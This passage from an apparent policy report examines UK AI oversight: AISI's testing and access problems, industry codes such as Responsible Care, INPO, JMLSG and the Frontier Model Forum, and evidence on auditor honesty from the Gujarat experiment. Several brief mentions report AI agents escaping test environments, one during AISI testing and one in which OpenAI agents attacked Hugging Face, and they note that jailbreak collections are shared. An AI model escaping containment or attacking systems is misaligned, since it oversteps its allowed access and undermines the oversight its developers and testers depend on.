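Matching reports would suggest a shared fault but would not show whether it lay in the model or in the products built on it. AISI has the skills to find out. In the example of omitted exceptions, its staff could give the model several thousand invented documents, with the important exception in different places, and count how often the summary left it out. They could then repeat the test on the bank's product. If both failed in the same way, the model would be the likely cause, and the FCA could share the result with the health and education regulators.

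AISI grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with £100 million. Its main job, according to Rough, is to test new types of model for potentially harmful capabilities before and after release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with recruiting leading technical staff for less than private companies pay. AI safety non-profits have adopted its testing software, and a sector regulator could use it for its own tests.

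AISI can also advise on policy. Narayan has asked it for evidence on whether the UK's cyber security framework should protect autonomous systems more clearly. That framework covers hospitals, energy and transport, so AISI's findings about a model could eventually affect what regulators in those sectors ask of operators.

AISI's priorities are an obstacle to more routine help. When ministers renamed the institute in 2025, they said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias. That clearly covers a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, but probably not one that leaves a repaid debt out of a loan summary, even if the same fault affects thousands of people in several sectors. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI now has a chance to prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers. Work for sector regulators would be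 one way to do so, though it would compete with security testing for the same engineers.

AISI can cause incidents as well as study them. One of the escapes in summer 2026 happened during its own testing, for which it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI stopped the activity, investigated and published the results, and it is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. A register that accepted reports only from companies would not have included this incident.

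### Why AISI needs permission

AISI can test a released model through the same interface as any customer. It needs the developer's help to test a model before release, run it with some safeguards switched off, or learn how the company trained it. No UK statute lets AISI demand access to an unreleased model, so the developer can decide when to share it and in what form.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are an exception because AISI can examine them after release without permission. Permission still matters most before a launch, while there is time to delay it, because after release other people have the files too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes such models as difficult to control once released.

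Relying on companies' consent caused trouble early. Leading companies had promised access to their models around the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, but by May 2024 the House of Commons science committee had found that the institute could not get into some of them. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish its reasons. Publicity might embarrass a company into cooperating, but it would not by itself let anyone test the model.

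By 2026, the US government's consent also mattered for British testing of advanced American models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing *The Telegraph*, reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed a decision to stop British officials from testing these models. The next day, the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation, after work with leading developers and the US government.

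AISI had access to models in late 2026, but either a company or the US government could withdraw it. A British law compelling developers to share their models might deal with a reluctant company, but it would be much less useful against an American order forbidding that company to share. Access alone is also not enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's own.

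### Skills and money

Sector regulators need at least enough technical skill of their own to ask AISI sensible questions and understand the answers. In 2024, the science committee doubted that they had enough. It noted that Ofcom, for example, was already taking on a broad set of new powers under the Online Safety Act. Greg Clark, its chair, said the committee was worried that regulators were "under-resourced compared to the finance that major developers can command".

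DSIT had announced £10 million that February to develop regulators' AI skills and tools. Split equally among the 14 bodies that ministers asked for updates, this would have given each about £700,000, enough for a handful of specialists for a year or two. The government had given ten times the total to the taskforce that became AISI. Concentrating the money made some sense, because 14 regulators could not each have built a laboratory for frontier models and would have wasted money trying. But a central body of AI experts lacks the knowledge of schools needed to advise Ofsted on which errors in a pupil's file matter.

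Regulators also differ in how they are funded. The FCA, Ofcom and the ICO charge fees to those they regulate, and the FCA can spread the cost of a new AI team over tens of thousands of firms. The Equality and Human Rights Commission depends on a government grant, which was about £17 million for all its work in 2024. Its remit covers discrimination in every sector, so it arguably has more uses of AI to watch than the FCA, with far less money.

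Regulators can reduce this inequality at little expense by pooling expertise. In June 2026 the DRCF published lessons from sessions in which its members compared their own use of generative AI. Staff who have seen a model invent a reference in their own office will probably ask a bank better questions about that problem. The Equality and Human Rights Commission would gain more from such sessions than most regulators, but it is not a DRCF member. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble the right skills.

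### Delay and duplication

Critics can argue that coordination is slow. The DRCF stopped taking evidence on agentic AI on 6 November 2025, published its foresight paper the following March and issued its joint statement at the end of October 2026, almost a year after the deadline. Narayan told Parliament that, over a similar period, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could manage reliably had been doubling every five months. At that rate it would have grown about fivefold while the regulators worked towards a common position, and he said the most recent models had substantially exceeded the trend. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the year went on coordination itself. The four regulators could also act separately in the meantime, and the FCA did not need the others' agreement to publish its own expectations in November.

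Critics also worry that shared work blurs responsibility. If a personal agent pays a fraudster, each of the four regulators could reasonably wait for another to act. A court could still distinguish their legal duties, which remain separate, but the victim may not know which regulator to contact.

Problems can also arise when regulators work separately. In its *Response to call for views* (2025), the banking trade body UK Finance told the DRCF that there was no consistent definition of "agentic AI", which made it hard for firms to classify risks and discuss them with regulators. Banks naturally prefer less paperwork, but inconsistent definitions could affect regulators too. If the FCA counted a chatbot that can make payments as an agent and the ICO did not, they would struggle to combine their incident reports, and a bank might have to keep two inventories of the same software.

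Delay is a much stronger objection to joint guidance than to pooled incident reports. Four regulators have to agree on every sentence of joint guidance, but they need only a common form to pool reports, and each can act on a report in its own sector the day it arrives. A fairly simple remedy for blurred responsibility is to name a lead regulator for each shared incident. If the bank, the hospital and the school all reported missing exceptions, the FCA might take the lead and ask the developer about them on behalf of all three. The developer could decline to answer unless one of the regulators could tie the fault to a power it already held, such as the ICO's over personal data.

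## What trade associations and industry codes can enforce

Companies in many industries have formed trade associations that write codes for their members, and a few of these associations also inspect and grade them. An association can act where no regulator has a remit, but only over companies that choose to join. A developer that declines to answer a British regulator may therefore still have to answer to other developers through an association it has joined.

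### How a principle becomes a code

Companies rarely volunteer for such rules. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, found them only in industries that citizens and governments distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. One was the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public blamed chemical companies in general. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

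The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, with ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to organise certain activities but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

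Adopting the codes was a condition of membership. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association relied on meetings where good performers could press poor ones to improve, an approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote.

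Competition law often limits how far rivals may punish one another through a trade association, and an association that expels a member loses both the member's fees and its influence over that company. Associations therefore seldom have a strong sanction. They can usually supply a standard and, among their own members, a responsible party, and they may also check compliance.

The sanction matters because each company benefits from the others' safety work whether or not it does its own. Suppose each of six companies could spend £10 million on a safety measure, and each measure would prevent £30 million in reputational losses, shared equally among the six. If all six act, each spends £10 million and avoids £30 million in losses. But a company's own measure saves it only £5 million, so it would be £5 million better off leaving the work to the other five. The association needs a penalty of more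 than £5 million to give each company a reason to take part. Some scholars think embarrassment, shared values and useful advice can replace a penalty, and King and Lenox used Responsible Care to test this.

### Pollution under Responsible Care

They used the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

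King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on the size of accidental spill that requires emergency action under US law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. For each branch of the industry in each year, they then estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit, and compared this with what it did emit:

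relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A positive score meant a facility was dirtier than others of its size and type. Each firm's score combined the scores of its facilities, with larger facilities given more weight. The study measured how the firm's score changed from year to year.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace.

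The evidence that the programme did not help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox used a method that compares each firm with its own record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method can estimate the programme's effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox did not measure accidents or how members dealt with suppliers, which the codes also covered.

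By 2002 the association had replaced the programme's old codes with what it called a modernised management system, as the Duke Chronicle reported in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 members also had to obtain certification from an outside body, which added the independent check that King and Lenox had found missing.

Adding third-party certification does not seem to have made much difference. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant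 effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Neither result rules out a small benefit. One possible explanation is that certifiers examined how companies managed pollution, so a plant with good procedures and high emissions could still pass.

The association's successor, the American Chemistry Council, publishes more favourable figures. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45% since 2017. Emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%, although 14% more facilities were reporting them. These figures can't show what the code contributed without a comparison with non-members.

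### Peer inspection in nuclear power

US electric utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

INPO monitors each plant's operating data and sends teams to inspect the plant. The teams include people on loan from other utilities, who know from their own plants where problems tend to arise. INPO gives the plant a numerical grade, briefs the chief executive and follows up on weaknesses. It doesn't publish the grades, but it brings chief executives together at a conference, where a bad grade is embarrassing. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed chief executives' involvement among five reasons the scheme works. Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission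 (NRC), the public regulator, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

A bad grade can also cost a plant money, because insurers refer to INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

The Price-Anderson Act also makes each company pay for the others' accidents. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute what the NRC calls retrospective premiums, capped at more than $150 million per reactor. An accident could also turn the public against nuclear power everywhere. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan, for example, Germany decided to close its reactors. The title of the main study of INPO, *Hostages of Each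 Other* by the political scientist Joseph Rees, refers to this shared fate.

INPO is backed by a regulator, the NRC, that can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. INPO rarely needs to go to the NRC, because chief executives know that it could if they ignored its inspectors.

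Nuclear plants have become much more reliable since the 1980s, when a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible power and shut down automatically about seven times a year. The World Nuclear News article *Nuclear the example for safety culture* gives later figures of about 91% and, for the average reactor, no automatic shutdowns. These numbers come from the industry, and there is no comparison group because every utility joined INPO. The NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

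Safety also pays better in nuclear power than in chemicals. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A utility that follows INPO's advice may recover the cost by generating more electricity, whereas a chemical company that cuts its emissions may get no financial return.

Of nine companies in a US government programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. The NRC plans fewer inspections of power plants, which Nieh has justified by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That seems risky, since fear of the NRC is part of what makes INPO effective. When a US commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chair William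 Reilly wanted it alongside strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

### How Treasury approval gives industry guidance legal weight

The UK also has a way to strengthen an association's rules without requiring the association to inspect anyone. The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG) consists of 14 financial trade associations, including UK Finance, the Building Societies Association and the Association of British Insurers. It writes guidance on how firms can comply with the laws against money laundering and terrorist financing.

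JMLSG drafts a change, consults on it, revises the text and sends it to the Treasury. Firms may use the new text at once, but it has legal status only once a minister approves it, according to notices collected in JMLSG's *Other helpful material* (2017). Courts and the FCA must then take the guidance into account in certain decisions, though it is still not binding.

Suppose a bank lets a man run his aunt's account under a power of attorney without checking who he is, and he uses it to launder money. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require the bank to make such checks, and guidance from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG) describes how. Before fining the bank under the regulations, the FCA must consider whether the bank followed the approved guidance. In a criminal case, the court must decide the same question. Having followed the guidance is good evidence in the bank's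 favour, though JMLSG warns that it does not guarantee the bank will escape liability. If the bank used another method, it can still argue that the method met the law, but it should have recorded its reasons.

Similar provisions apply to the crime of failing to report suspected money laundering, and to other professions. LSAG, the equivalent group for lawyers, tells barristers that they need not follow its guidance but their regulator may ask them to justify departing from it (LSAG, 2024).

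JMLSG uses "must" for a legal requirement and "should" for one way of meeting it, according to its FAQ. Compliance officers get practical instructions from people who understand banking, and a minister can refuse to approve a text that is too lenient, if officials know enough to notice.

Treasury approval can be slow. JMLSG announced in one notice that the Treasury had approved a paragraph published in July 2023 together with material published in September 2024, so the older text had waited at least 14 months. JMLSG itself can move faster. It consulted in June 2026 on changes to reflect new regulations and published the revised text by early September, according to A&O Shearman's *JMLSG publishes revisions to Part 1 of AML/CFT guidance* (2026).

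The associations supply only the standard. Parliament imposed the duty, the FCA checks compliance, and the FCA and the courts can punish a breach. The same method could work for a bank's use of AI. UK Finance could write guidance on checking AI summaries of loan applications, and Parliament could require the FCA to consider it when judging whether a bank had managed its risks properly. The method would not work for the model's developer without a further change in the law, because the developer has no general safety duty for the guidance to explain.

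### What techUK and sector bodies do with the principles

British trade associations have so far used the five AI principles mainly to advise their members. techUK, which represents technology companies from large AI developers to small software firms, worked with the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation on a collection of AI assurance techniques, launched in 2023. Companies contribute case studies of how they test or document their systems, and the collection shows how each case study relates to the principles. A bank could use it to see how other firms check for biased results.

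The Association of British Insurers published a guide to responsible AI for its members in 2024. Such guides help most when a regulator already has power over the firms they address. An insurer that ignores good advice about unfair pricing still has to answer to the FCA, but a developer that ignores techUK's case studies faces no comparable consequence.

techUK also represents its members to government, including on how far AI regulation should go. It can tell ministers when a proposed rule would be unworkable, but its members pay it partly to oppose rules they dislike. A code that seriously restrained its largest members would put these two jobs in conflict.

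### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Industry has more formal influence over technical standards. JTC 21, a joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, mainly for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants. Once the European Commission has formally accepted a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption is more valuable than Treasury approval of JMLSG's guidance, because anyone who challenges the company has to show that it broke the law despite following the standard.

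In early 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. It found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. One reason for the imbalance is that standards work takes years of meetings, and a large company can pay an engineer to attend them more easily than a charity can.

National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and the Commission can decline to accept a weak standard, so companies cannot determine the result by numbers alone. But whoever writes the first draft often determines what the others argue about. Company engineers may be the best people to specify how to measure a model's error rate, but they have no special authority to decide how many errors a job applicant should have to tolerate.

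### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers of the most capable models have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members' fees fund it, and it describes itself in *Our mission* as a non-profit that does not lobby. It concentrates on severe risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

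To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a documented record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists these criteria and a board with one representative from each of six companies. Most of these representatives work in policy or public affairs. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), by contrast, gets the attention of chief executives, who can order changes at a plant.

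By September 2026 the Forum's list of publications included 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. They cover how to test models for dangerous abilities, set thresholds for extra safeguards and secure AI agents, and how outsiders might assess a developer. Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles. Such tentative guidance is reasonable in a new field but hard to enforce. None of the listed publications is a binding code, an inspection report or a rating of a member.

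A 2025 brief on biological risk describes an emerging consensus among the Forum's members on when a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. A regulator could use such a threshold as a starting point. But each member still decides whether its own model has crossed it, and the Forum has announced no penalty for deciding wrongly.

The Forum has gone further in sharing information. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as ways to bypass safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. In a February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that members had exchanged collections of "jailbreaks" (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and had used what they learned to improve their models. It planned to try sharing with other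 frontier companies and to build further channels to governments where needed, but UK sector regulators do not automatically see any of this information.

The Forum also funds research through the AI Safety Fund, which companies and philanthropists created in 2023. The fund awarded $4 million in its first round and more than $5.2 million in its second. One grant helped SecureBio, a non-profit, develop a 322-question test on practical problems in virology. Safety teams and regulators can use the test on any model, including those from companies outside the Forum.

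| | Standard | Who must meet it | Check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Management practices | Members of the association | Self-assessment, with outside certification from 2005 | Expulsion, rarely if ever used |
| INPO | Operating practices and graded performance | Utilities with nuclear plants | Inspection by INPO staff and peers | Peer pressure, insurance costs and the NRC |
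| JMLSG | Guidance on meeting a legal duty | Firms that already have the duty | Supervision by the FCA and others | Fines and prosecution under existing law |
| Frontier Model Forum | Briefs and reports on good practice | Nobody, apart from the entry criteria | None published | None published |

### Would the nuclear model work for frontier AI?

Frontier developers share only some of INPO's advantages. One they share is small numbers, since the Forum has six members and each can see much of what the others release. But those six are not the whole industry. The board has no representative of xAI or of any Chinese developer, and a company can release a model without joining the Forum, just as the new reactor companies may try to operate without joining INPO. Expelling a member would also hurt the Forum financially. Its operating revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million, so if the six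 paid equal fees, losing one would cost it about $500,000 a year.

AI companies only partly share a reputation. A catastrophe caused by one model would probably bring restrictions on all of them, so each has some reason to care about the others' worst risks. But a company may benefit from a rival's ordinary faults. If one company's model leaves repaid debts out of loan summaries, a rival can offer the bank a better one. AI developers also don't have to help pay for each other's accidents, as US nuclear reactor operators do under the Price-Anderson Act.

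The UK has no equivalent of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" (quoted in King and Lenox), for frontier models. If the Forum discovered that a member had hidden a dangerous test result, it could tell AISI, but AISI could not order the company to withdraw the model. By contrast, legal duties and fines back the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Rivals do share some knowledge. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about Chinese competitors that copied their models' abilities by collecting the models' outputs. All three stood to gain commercially from stopping the copying. A company has less reason to reveal a flaw in its own training methods to rivals, who could use the information to overtake it or win its customers. King and Lenox note that government regulation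 had reduced competition between nuclear companies, which made it easier for a plant in Georgia to help one in Illinois.

Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear power with finance, also looked for mechanisms that one industry could not or should not borrow from another. Peer inspection looks like the easiest part of INPO to copy for AI. For example, engineers from one developer could examine another's test environments under rules that protected trade secrets. Shared liability and a regulator with the power to stop a release would need legislation.

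### Speed, expertise and self-interest

Supporters of industry codes can point out that developers know more about frontier models than anyone else, and that an association can publish advice long before Parliament could pass a law. The Forum published a brief on security practices for AI agents on 3 June 2026, almost five months before the DRCF's joint statement on agents. Companies may also be more willing to discuss a weakness with other companies' engineers than with an official who could fine them.

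But members may not follow advice as quickly as the Forum issues it. The month after the brief appeared, agents belonging to OpenAI, a founding member of the Forum, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The incident shows why outsiders would want someone to check whether members follow such advice, though it does not show that the brief was poor or that OpenAI had ignored it. The Forum has published no such checks.

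The more serious objection is that members write the standard that others will judge them by. They may, in good faith, prefer the tests they already run and the thresholds they expect to meet. A company that has spent heavily on testing for biological risks will probably agree more readily to a standard for those risks than to one for how its model treats job applicants. The Forum's board does not include people who might be harmed by a model, or the hospitals and banks that use it.

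INPO and JMLSG reduce this problem in different ways. INPO's members helped develop its standards, but its inspectors grade only plants they do not work for, and the NRC can carry out its own inspections. JMLSG's members write the guidance, but a minister must approve it before it carries legal weight. A minister could likewise review the Forum's biosafety threshold and ask AISI whether it is strict enough. The approved threshold would have force only if Parliament first required developers to manage the risk.

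## What happens when companies choose and pay their auditors

After the chemical industry added outside certification to its voluntary code in 2005, researchers found no measurable fall in emissions. One possible reason is that a company usually picks and pays its own outside auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked otherwise. Such an auditor risks losing a client every time it reports a failure.

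### When honesty pays

An auditor that cares only about money will report truthfully if the expected penalty for a false report is greater than the fees it would lose by telling the truth:

p × S > d × F

Here *p* is the chance that someone catches a false report, *S* is the penalty, *d* is how much less likely the client is to renew after a bad report, and *F* is the value of the client's future fees.

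Suppose a client's future fees are worth £100,000 to its auditor, an unfavourable report makes renewal 30 percentage points less likely, and the penalty for a false report is £200,000. Honest reporting would then cost the auditor an expected £30,000 (0.30 × £100,000), so the chance of detection must be above 15% (£30,000 ÷ £200,000) to deter a false report. If the regulator caught only 1 false report in 20, the expected penalty would be £10,000 and the auditor would make more money by lying. The regulator could then check more reports, raise the penalty above £600,000, or stop the client from choosing the auditor.

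The formula leaves out real auditors' concern for honesty and their professional standing. It also leaves out the money a dishonest auditor saves by not doing the work, and the new clients that a reputation for leniency can attract.

Hajda, Kalmenovitz and Xu, in *Contagious Deregulation*, measured how much business American auditors lose by issuing negative reports. Universities, charities and other bodies that spend more than a set amount of federal money must hire a private auditor to check their accounts and their compliance with the rules. In about 550,000 pairings of client and auditor between 1997 and 2021, a client that received a negative report was 11 percentage points less likely to use the same auditor the next year. Adjusting for differences such as the client's type or location reduced the gap to about 3 to 4 points. With a gap of 3.5 points, the chance of detection needed to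 keep the auditor in the illustration honest would be less than 2%.

But auditors seem to respond even to modest commercial pressure. The US government raised the threshold for these audits from $500,000 to $750,000, so some auditors lost clients who no longer needed them. Hajda and colleagues compared auditors who had clients below the new threshold with similar auditors who had none. The first group gave their remaining clients about 43% fewer negative reports than they otherwise would have, probably because each remaining client had become more valuable. The fall was about as large among clients who had been above the new threshold all along, which makes better behaviour by clients a less likely explanation.

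Barnett, in *Intermediaries Revisited*, thinks reputation only partly solves this problem. The usual view is that an auditor known for leniency will lose the public's trust, and then its business. But a new certifier needs years to build a name, and customers find it costly to switch, so an established certifier can lower its standards a long way before it loses them. Letting new certifiers enter the market more easily can make matters worse, because a certifier that earns less from its good name has less reason to protect it. Barnett suggests that certifiers organised as non-profits or partnerships may fail less often, since their managers have less to gain from lowering standards.

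### An experiment with 473 factories

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing their auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory of the kind studied hired a private auditor, who had to visit in three seasons of the year, measure pollution and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, an audit team could take on no more than 15 factories a year, an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

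Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the required measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

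Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 factories that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
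- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

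In the formula's terms, random assignment reduced *d* almost to zero, because an auditor no longer needed to please a factory to get work. The re-checks raised *p*. If each factory had an independent 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who filed false reports on ten factories would have had about an 89% chance of at least one re-check (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of readings in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23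 percentage points, or about 80%.

Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once. The researchers found that the same firm reported more violations at factories where it worked under the new rules, so the result is not explained by more honest firms volunteering for the new system.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for some of the overall difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

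The proportion of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Accurate reports led to improvement mainly at the dirtiest factories, probably because the board was most likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit.

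Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a lenient auditor would have attracted business despite the re-checks. Without re-checks, an assigned auditor could have kept the higher fee and skipped the measurements, or taken a bribe. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced a benefit of $7,300.

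### What Gujarat cannot show about AI

The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and there are reasons to doubt that they would fully apply to AI. Each pollutant in Gujarat had a numerical limit, and two laboratories using the same procedure should get similar readings. Two careful AI auditors could reach different results because they asked a model different questions. The developer might also change the model between the audit and the re-check, so a regulator would have to require the developer to preserve the version the first auditor tested.

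Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms able to do much the same job. Only a few companies build frontier models, and few outsiders have the skills to test them. If a regulator assigned one of three qualified auditors at random, each might still go easy on a developer that could later hire it as a consultant. And if an auditor spends months learning how a developer works, replacing that auditor every year would lose that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about each company.

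The regulator in the experiment could also disconnect a factory's electricity. No UK regulator has comparable power over a frontier model, so an honest report on a model might change nothing. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineering colleges might have started colluding with auditors if it had continued.

Still, the audit firms that worked under both systems had the same training and professional duties in each, and their reports changed when their incentives did. Professional standards alone did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat, which is a reason to doubt that they would keep AI auditors honest.

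Some countries prefer a milder remedy, changing the partner in charge of the audit every few years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied this practice at American listed companies in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*. They found little evidence that a new partner brought the benefits of a fresh look, and no general decline in audit quality the longer a partner stayed.

### Compulsory audits and the cheap end of the market

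A government that wants more checking can require more companies to buy audits. *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors* (Breuer, Le and Vetter, 2023) examines how such requirements affect the quality of financial audits. EU law requires limited companies to have their accounts audited, but each member state can exempt smaller private companies and set its own threshold. The researchers could therefore compare companies that had to be audited with similar ones that had a choice.

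The requirement made German companies above the threshold 63 percentage points more likely to get an audit. But among audited companies, those just above the threshold were much less likely than those just below it to use one of the four largest audit firms, which charge more and generally have a reputation for better work. Companies below the threshold had chosen to be audited and presumably wanted something useful, while many of those above it only needed to comply.

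Small audit firms sprang up to serve the companies that needed audits. Breuer and colleagues estimate that when the share of companies needing an audit rose by 10 percentage points, the number of audit firms rose by 7%. The number of auditors grew but their average pay fell, which suggests the new jobs went to less experienced people. The audit industry benefited most clearly. The researchers found no significant benefits for the companies or their stakeholders in productivity, tax collection or well-being.

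Using a large audit firm is only a rough sign of quality. Arthur Andersen, a leading firm, audited Enron and failed to stop a huge fraud there. Audits may also deter some frauds, which then never appear in the figures. But an earlier study had a similar result. *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-Wide Resource Allocation?* (Breuer, 2021) found only one effect of compulsory audits, a fixed cost that discouraged smaller companies from entering a market.

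A rule that every bank, hospital and school must have its AI audited would probably create a similar market. A hospital that wanted to know whether its software left allergies out of patients' records would pay for a thorough test, but one that only wanted a certificate could buy the cheapest audit that satisfied the rule. The government would have to specify what the audit must test, or the second hospital would meet its legal duty without learning whether its software left out allergies.

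### Credit ratings and the difficulty of taking power back

Governments can also come to depend so heavily on a private assessor that they struggle to do without it. *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck, 2017) describes how this happened with credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts.

Investors used credit ratings long before regulators relied on them. American regulators began to write ratings into their rules in the 1930s, and did so much more often from the 1970s, as financial markets grew more complicated. For example, a rule might require a bank to hold more money in reserve against a poorly rated investment. Ratings cost regulators little and saved them from judging thousands of borrowers themselves. By 2004, at least eight federal statutes, about 50 federal regulations and more than 100 state laws and regulations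 referred to them.

Since the 1970s, borrowers rather than investors have paid for most credit ratings. The law also began to treat highly rated debt more favorably, which gave borrowers even more reason to want a good rating. The three largest agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had about 95% of the world market, and official recognition made it harder for others to compete. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies badly underestimated the risk of investments built from mortgages. Adding more agencies would not necessarily have helped, because borrowers could have shopped around for the most generous rating.

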